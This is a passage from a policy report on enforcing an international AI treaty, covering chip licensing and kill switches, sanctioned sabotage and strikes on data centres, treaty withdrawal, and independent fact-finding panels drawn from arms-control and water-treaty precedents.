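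The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would let the Executive Council remotely disable chips whose compliance nobody can verify. It would also require operators to switch off chips whenever the treaty's technical body thinks the available checks are inadequate, with inspectors confirming that the chips stay off. This rule applies even without any sign of a violation and, unlike the precautionary pauses discussed earlier, has no time limit. The notes to the draft mention two stronger options that were left out. The United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters that would shut the clusters off permanently, or new chips could need licences from several parties.

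The length of a licence determines how much a violator can do after its rivals stop renewing it. With a 30-day licence, 10,000 H100 chips could still reach ten times the draft's cap. A three-day licence would hold them to roughly the cap, but holding 100,000 chips to it would require a licence of about seven hours. With licences that short, a brief fault in the renewal system could stop hospitals, banks and power companies from using AI.

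The number of signatures required to renew a licence matters just as much. If both powers must sign, either can shut down the other's AI industry whenever they quarrel, but if one signature is enough, a violator can license itself. To avoid both problems, the parties would need outside signatories. Suppose the United States, China and three neutral countries each hold a key, and any three signatures renew a licence. Neither power could then stop the other's chips without support from two of the neutrals, and a violator would need two other signatures to keep its chips running.

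This would also reduce the risk of accidental shutdowns. Suppose each holder has a 2% chance of failing to sign at a monthly renewal because of a technical fault or a political dispute. If both powers had to sign, the chips would stop by mistake about once every two years. If any three of the five holders could renew, that would happen about once in a thousand years. The second figure assumes that failures are unrelated, but one power could pressure all three neutrals at once.

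States would also have to trust the chips. Aarne and Petrie warn that one bloc could exploit deliberate flaws in the licensing mechanism to restrict another bloc's chips. They suggest putting two security processors in each device, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. This might raise the cost of the security features from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. Two processors would stop either bloc from secretly approving forbidden work, but a bloc that wanted to disable its rival's chips would only have to make its own processor produce wrong outputs.

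Random testing would catch some tampering. Aarne and Petrie calculate that if inspectors thoroughly tested one device in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. They note that a thief might need only one compromised device to copy a powerful model out of the system, and the same testing would have only a 0.1% chance of finding that device.

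Kill switches in chips already arouse political suspicion. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chips, and Nvidia publicly denied that its chips contained kill switches. A government with such suspicions will not easily accept chips that openly include a kill switch. Its military would also ask what would happen to the licences in a war. And a hacker who stole enough keys could halt a large part of a country's economy, so the enforcement system would become a target for sabotage.

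Licences seem most useful if their expiry slows the links between chips, as a partial pause does, and so blocks only large training runs. A mistaken or malicious refusal to renew one would then delay research without shutting down services that people depend on. Aarne and Petrie similarly discuss a baseline set of rules as a fallback.

### Article XII of the MIRI draft

None of this would affect chips that a state had hidden or made without the security processor. For those chips, Article XII of the MIRI draft authorises "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks to sabotage AI development, seizing chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. Any party may take them against any state or group, even one that has not joined the treaty.

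The acting state needs credible evidence that the target is building or deploying superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or is about to. Its action must be necessary and proportionate. Force is a last resort, so trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council normally come before it. The MIRI Technical Governance Team describes the intended order as sanctions, then cyber operations, then seizing or disabling hardware.

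When it begins the action, or as soon as security permits, the acting state must publish its purpose, the activities and assets it is attacking, and the conditions under which it will stop. The state may not use the action to take territory or change a government. It must stop when the coalition certifies that the threat has ended, when the target has verifiably given up the chips, or when the acting state decides that the danger is over. Other parties promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards, and if it finds one unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it can respond with sanctions or extra monitoring.

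Scher and colleagues give two reasons for writing the use of force into a treaty. They expect that leaders who understood the danger would use force anyway, and explicit rules can limit how they use it. They also expect a clear threat to deter violations better than a vague one. If superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, as they believe, a treaty whose strongest penalty was a fine would leave every other country relying on the violator's restraint.

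The safeguards are weaker than they look. The acting state judges for itself whether its evidence is credible, and review comes only after the attack. The state must try sanctions first, except in emergencies and time-sensitive situations. Ten thousand chips can exceed the draft's cap in three days, so a government could describe nearly every large hidden run as time-sensitive.

Reviews would also be hardest in the cases that mattered most, such as a US strike on a Chinese site, because both countries would sit on the Council that judged the strike. The rest of the draft uses inspections and short deadlines to try to make such a strike less likely. Scher and colleagues hope these are fast enough for parties to wait for a ruling before using force, but concede that no agreement can make them wait.

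### Deterrence by sabotage without a treaty

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states could deter each other without any agreed limits. Under what they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state would hold back from an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI because it would expect rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals could begin with spying and covert interference in training runs, then launch cyberattacks on power supplies or cooling systems, and finally bomb data centres.

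The proposal needs no trust and no new institution. Large data centres are easy to find, depend on equipment that takes months to replace, and are hard to defend completely. Major powers already have the means to attack them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also recommend making the steps of escalation clear in advance, building data centres away from cities, and giving rivals more insight into AI projects, so that fewer attacks happen by mistake. Fear of sabotage could push the two powers towards a treaty with inspections, since an inspected project would be less likely to be attacked.

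The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. Here, the threatening state would have to act before its rival succeeded, based on its own estimate of what a training run would produce. If it waited for proof and the run gave its rival a decisive lead, it might no longer be able to respond.

Intentions are also easy to misread. A cluster built for medical research could look from outside much like the start of a bid for dominance. Without agreed limits, neither government would know exactly what would provoke the other, and a cautious one might strike early. Covert sabotage is less likely to start a war than a missile strike, but it also deters less, because engineers may mistake a corrupted training run for an ordinary fault. They may also blame sabotage for a fault that nobody caused.

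The advantages of Article XII are a defined limit, inspectors who can check before anyone uses force, and published conditions for stopping. Deterrence by sabotage could begin at once, while the political will for the MIRI draft does not exist. A treaty would give both governments more information and more time before they had to decide whether to carry out sabotage, though the threat of it would remain.

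### Self-defence and nuclear-armed targets

Article XII of the MIRI draft is based on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state may also act against an attack that is about to happen. The classic test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. Under that test, the need for self-defence must be so immediate that it leaves no other means and no time to deliberate. A training run is not an armed attack, and the harm it might cause could be years away.

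States have rejected a similar claim before. In 1981, Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor and said it was preventing a future nuclear attack. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter. Supporters of early action reply that requiring an imminent attack makes sense when armies are gathering at a border. If the last chance to stop a superintelligence comes before it exists, they argue, a state that waits for an imminent attack will act too late. This is a serious moral argument, but any government could use it against any technology it feared, and few lawyers accept it as the law.

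A treaty can't fully solve the legal problem. The UN Charter prevails over conflicting agreements, and countries outside the treaty have not consented to attacks on their territory. Members could consent in advance to attacks on their own territory, but lawyers disagree about whether such consent would be valid, and a government that denied violating the treaty would probably withdraw its consent.

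The practical problem is more serious. Scher and colleagues list precedents such as Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, but all the targets were countries without nuclear weapons. The United States and China, the two most likely sites of a forbidden training run, both have them. If American missiles hit a Chinese data centre, commanders in Beijing would have minutes to decide whether the next ones were aimed at their nuclear forces, and they would give little weight to the promise not to retaliate.

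Uncertain evidence makes this worse. In the earlier example, two independent alarms raised the probability of a violation to 84%, so about one in six strikes launched on that evidence would hit a country that had kept the agreement. Between nuclear powers, Article XII is therefore more useful as a warning than as a plan, and the warning works only if each side doubts that the other would back down. The threat is more credible against a smaller state, provided the two powers agree.

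### The 2025 strikes on Iran

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, military targets and scientists the next day, while Iran and the United States were still negotiating. On 21 June, American bombers struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and an American submarine fired cruise missiles at a complex in Isfahan. The fighting stopped on 24 June.

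The strikes badly damaged Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but how long they delayed the programme was much less clear. Donald Trump said the strikes had obliterated the sites. US agencies, which could not send people to inspect the damage, gave differing estimates: a leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months, the CIA said that rebuilding key facilities would take years, and the Pentagon settled on one to two years.

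Nobody outside Iran could establish what had happened to the enriched uranium either. Iran had more than 400 kilograms enriched to 60%, which France told the Security Council was enough for about ten nuclear devices. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in early July, and inspectors left the country. As of 18 October 2025, the agency had no information on the state of the stockpile.

Inspectors had lost access to undeclared sites before the strikes, because Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol in February 2021, but they could still measure the declared uranium until June 2025. After the United States and Israel began attacking Iran again on 28 February 2026, the IAEA reported that it had lost track of nuclear material and equipment at all of Iran's declared facilities, including its stock of centrifuges, and judged that it could not recover that knowledge.

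On 17 June 2026, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that was meant to end almost four months of open conflict. It allowed 60 days to negotiate a final agreement and provided for diluting the enriched uranium under IAEA supervision. But by 10 July, France was telling the Security Council that Iran had broken the memorandum with new attacks, which had set off a cycle of reprisals. At the start of October, Britain said the IAEA still could not verify the size, composition or location of the stockpile.

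Supporters of the strikes can point out that Iran lost most of its known enrichment capacity and that nobody has reported an Iranian bomb, but nobody knows whether Iran would have built one without the strikes. Critics can point to Iraq, which pursued a large secret enrichment programme after the Osirak raid. Iran's programme may now be both smaller and more hidden, and outsiders have no reliable way to find out.

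The missing uranium is the part of this case most relevant to AI, because bombs that destroy a data centre may likewise miss copies of a model's weights. An attacked government would probably expel foreign inspectors, as Iran did in effect, and its rivals would then have to guess where the copies were. A strike during training would accomplish more than one afterwards because it could prevent the model from being finished, though the developer might restart from a saved copy elsewhere.

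### Leaving the treaty

A party that discovers a violation can also withdraw. The United States did this with the INF Treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia for years of developing a forbidden cruise missile. Withdrawal let the United States build similar missiles, but Russia kept the ones it had, and the treaty no longer limited how many more either country could build. Under an AI treaty, withdrawal would make the violator's secret training lawful. Withdrawal makes sense mainly when the violation is so large that the treaty restrains only the party that obeys it. For smaller violations, suspending particular benefits keeps the inspectors in place.

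Withdrawal can also help a violator escape. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, after the IAEA had demanded access and answers about a suspected enrichment programme. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions, at times severe, but North Korea has not disarmed. The MIRI team presents North Korea and Iran as examples of how other countries can respond to dangerous programmes. The two cases also suggest a less reassuring pattern, since other states attacked Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, but came to tolerate a nuclear-armed North Korea.

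The MIRI draft tries to close this exit. A party may leave if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but it must give 12 months' notice. During that year, it must hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment under the treaty bodies' supervision. After leaving, it can still face action under Article XII. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go beyond the precedents they found.

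A year's notice of withdrawal protects the other parties only if the chips stop early in that year. If 100,000 H100 chips kept running all year, they could do more than a thousand times the computing that the cap allows for one training run. The departing government could also expel the inspectors on the first day. It would gain less by doing so if the chips needed licences signed by other countries, because the chips would stop running once those countries stopped signing.

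But fewer governments will join a treaty that is harder to leave. Neither the United States nor China is likely to accept losing its whole AI industry if it leaves, particularly if it leaves because the other cheated. The treaty could make the conditions for leaving depend on who was at fault. A party could leave on ordinary notice if it had no unresolved case against it, or if a formal finding had confirmed a grave violation by the other side. A party under investigation would have to keep its largest clusters idle and under seal until the case ended.

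## Independent decisions on contested findings

Keeping a suspect's clusters sealed until its case ends is fair only if someone can decide the case. The accuser can't do that alone because the accused would reject the result, and the accused has an interest in clearing itself. States in this position have sometimes turned to outsiders, whose powers range from carrying messages to issuing binding judgments.

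### Six ways to involve an outsider

A government or official who offers good offices gets the two sides talking but proposes nothing. A mediator also suggests terms. A fact-finding commission establishes what happened and leaves the parties to decide what to do about it. A neutral expert answers a technical question, such as whether a dam's design meets a treaty's specifications. Arbitrators decide legal questions as well as factual ones, usually on a tribunal the parties set up for one case. In judicial settlement, a standing court decides the dispute.

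| Form | Who appoints the outsider | What the outsider decides | Whether it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good offices | Both parties accept a volunteer, such as a neutral government | Nothing | No |
| Mediation | Both parties accept a mediator | Nothing, but the mediator proposes terms | No |
| Fact-finding | The parties, usually with some neutral members | Facts, and sometimes who was to blame | Usually not |
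| Neutral expert determination | The parties, or an authority that the treaty names | Technical facts, and whether they satisfy a technical rule | Only if the treaty provides for it |
| Arbitration | Each party appoints some members, and the rest are neutral | Facts, law and usually the remedy | Yes |
| Judicial settlement | Most of the judges already hold office | Facts, law and the remedy | Yes, if both states have accepted the court's jurisdiction |

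A binding decision gives the losing state a legal duty to comply, but it doesn't follow that anyone can make it comply.

In a dispute over a training run, the main factual question would be how many operations the chips carried out. A legal question might be whether the developer's trial runs count as training. The remedy would determine what happens to the model and the chips. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues settles some legal questions in advance, which would leave mostly factual disputes. Its definition of training includes large-scale trial runs that adjust a model's weights. It counts operations in two ways and uses the higher figure, to stop developers from lowering the total by changing number formats. It also presumes that unauthorised development beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so nobody has to prove intent.

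### What independence is worth

Whether a body is independent depends on who appoints and can remove its members, who pays for it, whether it can get evidence without one party's permission, and whether a party can veto its decisions. A weakness in one of these can undermine its independence even if the others are strong. For example, experts with secure jobs and ample funds can't settle much if they see only the evidence the accused state chooses to show them.

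Independence affects how much other governments can learn from a finding. To use invented rates, if a government would accuse its rival 90% of the time when the rival had cheated and 45% of the time when it had not, its accusation would only double the odds of a violation. An observer who began at 50% would move to 67%. If an independent panel would find a violation in 85% of real cases and 10% of the others, its finding would multiply the odds by 8.5, and the same observer would move from 50% to 89%. Whatever the real rates, if the accused could veto a finding, it would do so whether or not it was guilty, so other governments would learn nothing from the absence of a finding.

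### The Executive Council's voting problem

The United States and China could each block a finding against itself in the draft's Executive Council, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes as a possible "neutral arbitrator". The two countries may remain the Council's only members, and each can veto findings and penalties as well as inspections. The latest full draft requires consensus for every proactive decision, and its article on disputes does not make an accused member stand aside.

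The treaty's technical body could not decide contested findings independently. The Council appoints its director-general by consensus for a four-year term, renewable once, so either power could block a second term. Dismissal also requires consensus, so neither power could remove the director-general alone. But the Council sets the body's budget, and its members fund it and can each veto the body's decisions. The body's only strength is access to evidence, since it receives declarations and monitoring data, but it still needs the Council's approval for a challenge inspection.

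An earlier version, *Article III* on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, had no such veto. It proposed a 15-member council, with a seat for each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten seats filled by a conference of all the treaty's members. A majority could approve a challenge inspection, so eight votes would be enough with everyone present. An accused great power could still vote on its own case, but it would have only one of the 15 votes. All treaty members would share the costs on a scale based on the UN's.

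Scher and colleagues attribute the newer arrangement to "underlying geopolitical realities". They argue that no agreement can work without the United States and China, and that a smaller council can change the rules faster. They also want to give each power the assurance it needs while limiting its autonomy as little as possible. Their reasoning assumes that neither power would accept a body that could rule against it.

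Good evidence supports that assumption. The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow had no outside referee, and their consultative commissions could act only when both sides agreed. Neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. The United States withdrew its acceptance in the 1980s after Nicaragua sued it, and China refused to take part in the arbitration that the Philippines began over the South China Sea.

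But both powers have given up a veto elsewhere. They joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives an accused state no vote on whether an inspection goes ahead, although a 1998 American law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. They also joined the World Trade Organization, where a losing state could not block a ruling by itself. The assumption is therefore too broad, and these precedents help to show which decisions rivals will leave to others.

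### Five admirals and the Dogger Bank

On the night of 21 October 1904, a Russian fleet on its way to fight Japan fired on British trawlers near the Dogger Bank in the North Sea. Its officers mistook them for Japanese torpedo boats. In about twelve minutes, the fleet sank one trawler, killed two fishermen and wounded six. Britain prepared its navy for war.

France, which was allied with Russia and on good terms with Britain, suggested a commission of inquiry under the Hague Convention of 1899. The Convention provided for inquiries into facts alone, in disputes that involved neither honour nor vital interests. But this dispute did involve honour, and the two governments also asked the commission to assign blame. *The Dogger Bank Case*, a summary by the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, lists the members as five admirals, from the British, Russian, American, French and Austrian navies.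 Britain and Russia therefore each had a vote but no veto. The governments signed their agreement on 25 November, and the commission reported three months later.

*Ambassador Choate to the Secretary of State* (Choate, 1905) forwarded the full report from London to Washington. Most of the commissioners concluded that there had been no torpedo boats nearby, that the Russian commander, Admiral Rozhestvensky, was responsible, and that opening fire was not justifiable. Another Russian division had passed the same trawlers earlier, lit them with a searchlight, seen that they were harmless and sailed on. The commissioners also suspected that the flagship's lookouts had mistaken a Russian cruiser, the *Aurora*, for an enemy. They said they had too little information to explain why the firing to port had continued.

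The Russian commissioner recorded his disagreement in the report. He remained convinced that suspicious vessels had approached the fleet with hostile intent. Yet all the commissioners agreed that the trawlers had committed no hostile act and that Rozhestvensky had tried to protect any boats he recognised as trawlers. In the last paragraph, they declared that nothing in the report discredited the admiral's military qualities or humanity.

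The commissioners had to bargain over this tactful wording. According to a 1905 newspaper account, *The North Sea Outrage*, the British commissioner wanted the report to state that Rozhestvensky "had no right to fire", and the American supported him. The Russian threatened not to sign, and the British and American commissioners gave way after the French admiral intervened. A commissioner from a neutral country isn't necessarily neutral. In the same account, the American once voted against a point that he thought favoured Russia, then changed his vote when he learned that his British colleague had voted for it.

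Russia accepted the report and paid Britain about $300,000. The Spectator (1905) praised the commission for assigning responsibility correctly while taking full account of the Russian officers' circumstances. The inquiry let Russia admit a mistake without admitting a crime, which would have been much harder in a public quarrel between the two governments.

It was also an unusually easy case. The shooting was over, the trawlers were no secret, and Russia was already losing one war and could hardly fight another. An AI dispute might concern an ongoing project that a government values at far more than $300,000. Still, each government accepted a process in which it could be outvoted on the facts of an incident involving its navy.

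### The Indus treaty with one party absent

India and Pakistan have shared the rivers of the Indus basin under a treaty since 1960. Each appoints a commissioner, and the two first try to settle any question themselves. If they fail, certain technical matters go to a Neutral Expert, usually an engineer, and other disputes go to a seven-member Court of Arbitration. Each side appoints two of the court's members, and the other three are neutral. If the governments can't agree on the neutral members, they draw lots to decide who chooses them. For the engineer among those three, the draw is between the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the rector of Imperial College London.

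The dispute system in the Indus Waters Treaty settled two disagreements between India and Pakistan over Indian dams. In 2007, a Neutral Expert approved most of the design of the Baglihar dam but required some changes. In 2013, a Court of Arbitration let India divert water at Kishenganga as long as it left a minimum flow for Pakistan. Both governments accepted both decisions, although they were nuclear-armed rivals that had fought several wars.

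The next dispute was over the designs at Kishenganga and at Ratle on the Chenab river. In 2016, Pakistan asked for a court and India asked for an expert. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Supplemental Award on the Competence of the Court* dates India's request to 4 October 2016. The competing requests exposed a flaw in the treaty, which gave the World Bank a role in both appointments but no clear way to choose between them. The bank paused both because the court and the expert might reach contradictory decisions. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings (India v. Pakistan)* records that the bank appointed the engineer Michel Lino as Neutral Expert on 13 October 2022. The bank also let the court go ahead, and India boycotted it, calling it illegal.

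In April 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India announced that it was holding the whole Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance". The court in The Hague ruled that one party could not end the court's jurisdiction on its own, according to Dawn's *The Hague court delivers major blow to India’s IWT suspension*. India then stopped attending the Neutral Expert's proceedings too, although it had started them.

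The expert continued without India. In a letter that the Permanent Court of Arbitration (2025) sent on his behalf in December, he confirmed that he would base his decision on the first round of submissions and one site visit if India did not take part. He kept inviting India to comment and promised to consult both sides if it returned.

Pakistan feared that Lino's ruling would come too late. India's schedule had the concrete of one spillway reaching its full height by 31 January 2027. Pakistan argued that changing the design after that would be difficult, expensive and perhaps impossible, so it asked for a partial decision by mid-June 2026. Lino refused because the parts of the design depended on each other, and he did not think saving a few months was worth the risk that judging some parts first might "fatally compromise the quality" of his decision.

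On 31 August 2026, the court held unanimously that neither the treaty nor international law permitted India's suspension, The Wire reported. It also barred India from pouring concrete above certain levels at Ratle until 90 days after the expert's final decision, which is due in July 2027, according to Arab News. India rejected both decisions. It had already called a May award on water storage "null and void", ThePrint (2026) reported.

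India's withdrawal could not stop the proceedings, so Pakistan obtained a legal ruling that it could show to other governments and lenders. But neither the court nor the expert could bring India back into the treaty. The interim order is the most useful part of this precedent for AI, because a developer could complete many forbidden runs in the years these proceedings have taken.

India's absence also left its two seats on the court empty, which can distort a result. Suppose each side's appointees always vote for their own side, and each neutral independently judges correctly 80% of the time. On a full court, a claim without merit succeeds only if at least two of the three neutrals are mistaken, so it fails about 90% of the time. If the other side's seats are empty, one mistaken neutral is enough, and the claim fails only 51% of the time. This problem doesn't affect a unanimous award, because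 all the neutrals supported it. A treaty could avoid the problem by suspending the votes of one side's appointees whenever the other side leaves its seats empty.

### Trade appeals without judges

States can quietly disable a tribunal by refusing to appoint its members. In the World Trade Organization, a panel hears a dispute first, and the loser can appeal to the Appellate Body, which should have seven judges, three of whom hear each appeal. A ruling takes effect unless every member state, including the winner, agrees to reject it, but appointing a new judge requires every state's consent.

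American officials had complained for years that the judges on the World Trade Organization's appeals body exceeded their powers, missed deadlines and treated their earlier rulings as precedent. The United States began to block appointments, and since 11 December 2019 too few judges have been in office to hear a new appeal. A state that loses before a panel can now keep the ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal that nobody can hear. Indonesia did this in December 2022 after losing a case that the European Union had brought against Indonesia's ban on nickel ore exports.

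In 2020, the European Union, China and other members of the World Trade Organization agreed to send appeals among themselves to arbitrators from a pool of ten. In July 2025, the arbitrators ruled against China in a patent case brought by the European Union. So China has accepted binding decisions by outsiders in commercial disputes. The United States has not joined, and the arrangement gives no protection against a state that stays out.

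The judges' seats could easily be left empty, even though their rulings were hard to block. An AI treaty that forbade vetoes over findings would have the same weakness if both powers had to approve the panel's members each time a term ended. Members could instead stay in office until their successors arrive.

### Assigning blame in Syria

After the first reports of chlorine attacks in Syria in 2014, the OPCW sent a fact-finding mission that could establish whether chemical weapons had been used but not who had used them. In August 2015, the UN Security Council unanimously created a joint body with the OPCW to identify those responsible. It blamed Islamic State for mustard gas attacks and the Syrian government for several chlorine attacks and for the sarin that killed scores of people at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia, Syria's ally, disputed the evidence and the methods, and in October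 and November 2017 it vetoed three attempts to extend the body's mandate.

Other governments then went to the OPCW's full membership, where nobody has a veto. In June 2018, the members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify perpetrators itself. In 2020, its new investigation team found reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine at Ltamenah. The team later blamed the air force for chlorine attacks at Saraqib and Douma, and Islamic State for another mustard gas attack.

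Western governments accepted the findings about the Syrian government. Syria and Russia rejected them, and Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign blame. In April 2021, the OPCW's members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation, the first such penalty it had imposed. The penalty had little effect on Bashar al-Assad, who stayed in power until rebels overthrew him in December 2024.

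The Douma case also shows the risk of keeping disagreement private. In 2019, somebody leaked an OPCW inspector's assessment that the gas cylinders had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from the air. Critics treated its absence from the official report as proof of a cover-up. The OPCW replied that the inspector had not been part of the core team and had lacked evidence available to others. Its investigators later concluded that a helicopter had dropped the cylinders. If the first report had included and answered the assessment, critics would have had less reason to allege a cover-up.

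If the United States and China were the only parties to an agreement, neither could turn to other members after a veto. They would have to give other countries a role before any dispute began.

### Why arms disputes rarely reach a court

The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement contains an arbitration clause that no state is known to have used. The state and the agency each name an arbitrator, and those two choose a third. If either side fails to name one within 30 days, the other can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to do it, which is a sensible default. However, the clause excludes disputes over the Board of Governors' findings of noncompliance, the kind most likely to need arbitration. Iran, for example, could not have used it to contest the Board's 2005 decision.

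Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, two states can take a dispute to the International Court of Justice only by mutual consent. Dunworth thinks this requirement probably makes the clause redundant, and no state had used it by 2019. The OPCW's political bodies can ask the court for an advisory opinion without the accused state's consent, but they had not done so by then either. In 2014, the Marshall Islands sued all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate disarmament. Only Britain had both joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted the court's jurisdiction. The court dismissed the case against Britain too, because it saw no evidence that the two countries had a legal dispute when the case began.

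Dunworth suggests that negotiators preferred to keep such disputes inside the treaty. Governments may fear losing control over the remedy more than an outside opinion on the facts. Britain and Russia let admirals judge an incident at sea, and the United States and China agreed to inspections that neither could veto. But no great power has let outsiders decide what it must do about its own weapons. Scher and colleagues are therefore probably right that the United States and China would insist on controlling severe penalties, but they have less reason to give each country a veto over factual findings.

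### A panel for AI disputes

An AI treaty could leave the Executive Council in place and add a panel that decides only facts. Before the limits took effect, the two powers would approve a roster of perhaps 60 technical experts from other countries, with a few lawyers to interpret the treaty's definitions. When a dispute arose, each power could strike up to 20 names, and a public draw would select three of those left. Each power would add one member of its own, as Britain and Russia did. If one power refused to appoint a member, the other's member could not vote, so the outcome would always depend on two of the three neutrals. The time limits in the table are illustrative.

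| Stage | Who decides | Time limit | What happens if one side refuses to take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | A draw from the roster | 1 day | The draw goes ahead |
| Interim order, such as extending a pause | The three neutral members | 2 days | The order rests on the evidence available |
| Facts | The full panel | 21 days | The panel reports the refusal and decides without that side |
| Remedy | The Executive Council, from penalties listed in the treaty | 14 days | The listed minimum penalty takes effect |

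The panel would answer narrow questions, such as whether a named cluster carried out more than 10²⁴ FLOP of training between two dates. It could also find the evidence insufficient, as the admirals did about the firing to port. A finding would stand unless both powers rejected it, which is the World Trade Organization's rule for adopting rulings. The MIRI draft offers a modest precedent, since its director-general can make urgent changes to the training thresholds that last 30 days without the Council's approval.

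Separating facts from remedies should make the experts' work easier. In the South Korean case, the IAEA's governors avoided a finding because it would have obliged them to report the country to the Security Council. Experts who don't choose the penalty have less reason to slant their findings. The separation can't be perfect, since the experts will know which penalties could follow. The treaty also shouldn't divide the facts too finely, for the reason Lino gave at Ratle. An estimate of the operations in a run may depend on the power readings, the chips' efficiency and the declared jobs together.

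Panel members who disagreed would publish their reasons, leaving out any secrets. Other governments could then see whether a dissenter had found an error or had simply supported the country that appointed him, though a losing government would certainly quote a dissent in its favour. The powers should also pay for the panel several years in advance, so that neither could cut off its funding during a case.

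The classification problem from the Indus treaty would remain. An accused party could insist that the panel had no power to decide a dispute because it was about law, or because the site was military and outside the treaty. The panel itself should rule on that objection within days, and any interim order should stay in force until it does.

### Where neutral experts would come from

Very few people have trained the most capable models. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. They also quote the head of an Amazon research lab, who would trust fewer than 150 people with "a giant dollar amount of compute" to build a frontier model. Most of these people work for American or Chinese companies, and many own shares in them. A year away from the industry would weaken those ties, but AI changes so fast that an expert's knowledge would also go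 out of date.

The panel would not need many former developers, because measuring a training run is easier than designing one. Specialists in power measurement, computer networks and statistics could do much of the work, and national supercomputing centres and universities in many countries employ them. One or two former developers could explain what a training method would make possible. The panel would depend on them much more if the dispute were about a new algorithm rather than FLOP.

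Pay is less of an obstacle for a part-time roster than for an inspectorate. Paying each of 60 experts a retainer of $50,000 a year would cost $3 million a year, slightly less than leaving 10,000 chips idle for one week at the rate used earlier. Part-time roles would also avoid a limit like the OPCW's seven-year cap on employment, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame for a loss of expertise there.

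Nationality is harder to deal with. Britain, Japan and the Netherlands have skilled engineers but are American allies, and other countries depend on Chinese trade or investment. Requiring both powers to approve candidates in advance would exclude anyone either power regarded as hostile. It would also favour people who had never publicly criticised either power and might be reluctant to do so in a decision.

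### What a rejected ruling can still do

Great powers have ignored even binding rulings. In 1986, the International Court of Justice ruled against the United States for mining Nicaragua's harbours and supporting the contras, and Washington vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. China rejected the South China Sea award in 2016 and kept its artificial islands. Sometimes great powers have partly complied later. Russia boycotted an arbitration over the Greenpeace ship *Arctic Sunrise*, which it had seized in 2013, but in 2019 it paid the Netherlands €2.7 million to settle the matter.

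A finding against the United States or China would probably not make either country give up a model it considered vital. But it could still lead other countries to act, if they had promised to. Neutral states that held some of the chips' licence keys, or guarded chips that each power had deposited, could undertake to act on the panel's findings. The violator's licences would then lapse even if it rejected the ruling. Both powers would understand this when they negotiated, and might resist the arrangement because it amounted to a binding remedy.

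A panel might do the most good when it cleared the accused. With the error rates assumed earlier, a finding of no violation would lower an observer's estimate of the probability of a violation from 50% to about 14%. A government that had made the accusation in good faith could then withdraw it and cite the panel, including its own member, as the reason.

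## Protecting secrets during a dispute

A panel needs evidence to clear or convict a government, but both the accuser and the accused will want to withhold some of it. The accuser has to protect the people and instruments it used to detect the alleged violation, while the accused has to protect its models, code and data, along with any military work at the same site.

### What each side has to hide

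A state that shows its evidence of a violation often reveals how it got that evidence. In 1995, the American ambassador in Delhi confronted Indian officials with satellite photographs of preparations for a nuclear test, and India called the test off. The photographs reportedly taught the Indians what the satellites could detect. They hid their next preparations much better, and the tests of May 1998 took the CIA by surprise. In an AI dispute, the source might be an engineer whose employer could identify her from one detail in a log.

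An accused state's secrets vary widely in size. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about two terabytes. A training method may fit on a few pages, and the count of chips available to a military is a single number. A safeguard that keeps the weights from leaving the building may do nothing to protect the short facts that a rival government would most like to know.

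The verifier's tests can be secret too. *AI Verification: Infrastructure for Prosperity, Governance, and Peace* (Harack, 2026) gives the example of a test for knowledge of biological weapons, which may contain such knowledge. A developer that saw the questions beforehand could also train its model to pass the test.

### The 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, but allowed sea- and air-launched missiles with the same ranges. As early as 2008, American officials saw Russian activity that worried them, and they raised it with Moscow in 2013. In July 2014, they publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* notes that the accusation included no evidence or details of the missile.

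Outsiders had to guess what the Americans had seen. One theory was that Russia had tested a naval missile from the wrong kind of launcher. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Still Violating INF Treaty, U.S. Says*, congressional researchers doubted this because officials kept describing the missile as ground-launched. Moscow called the American charge of a treaty violation "completely false".

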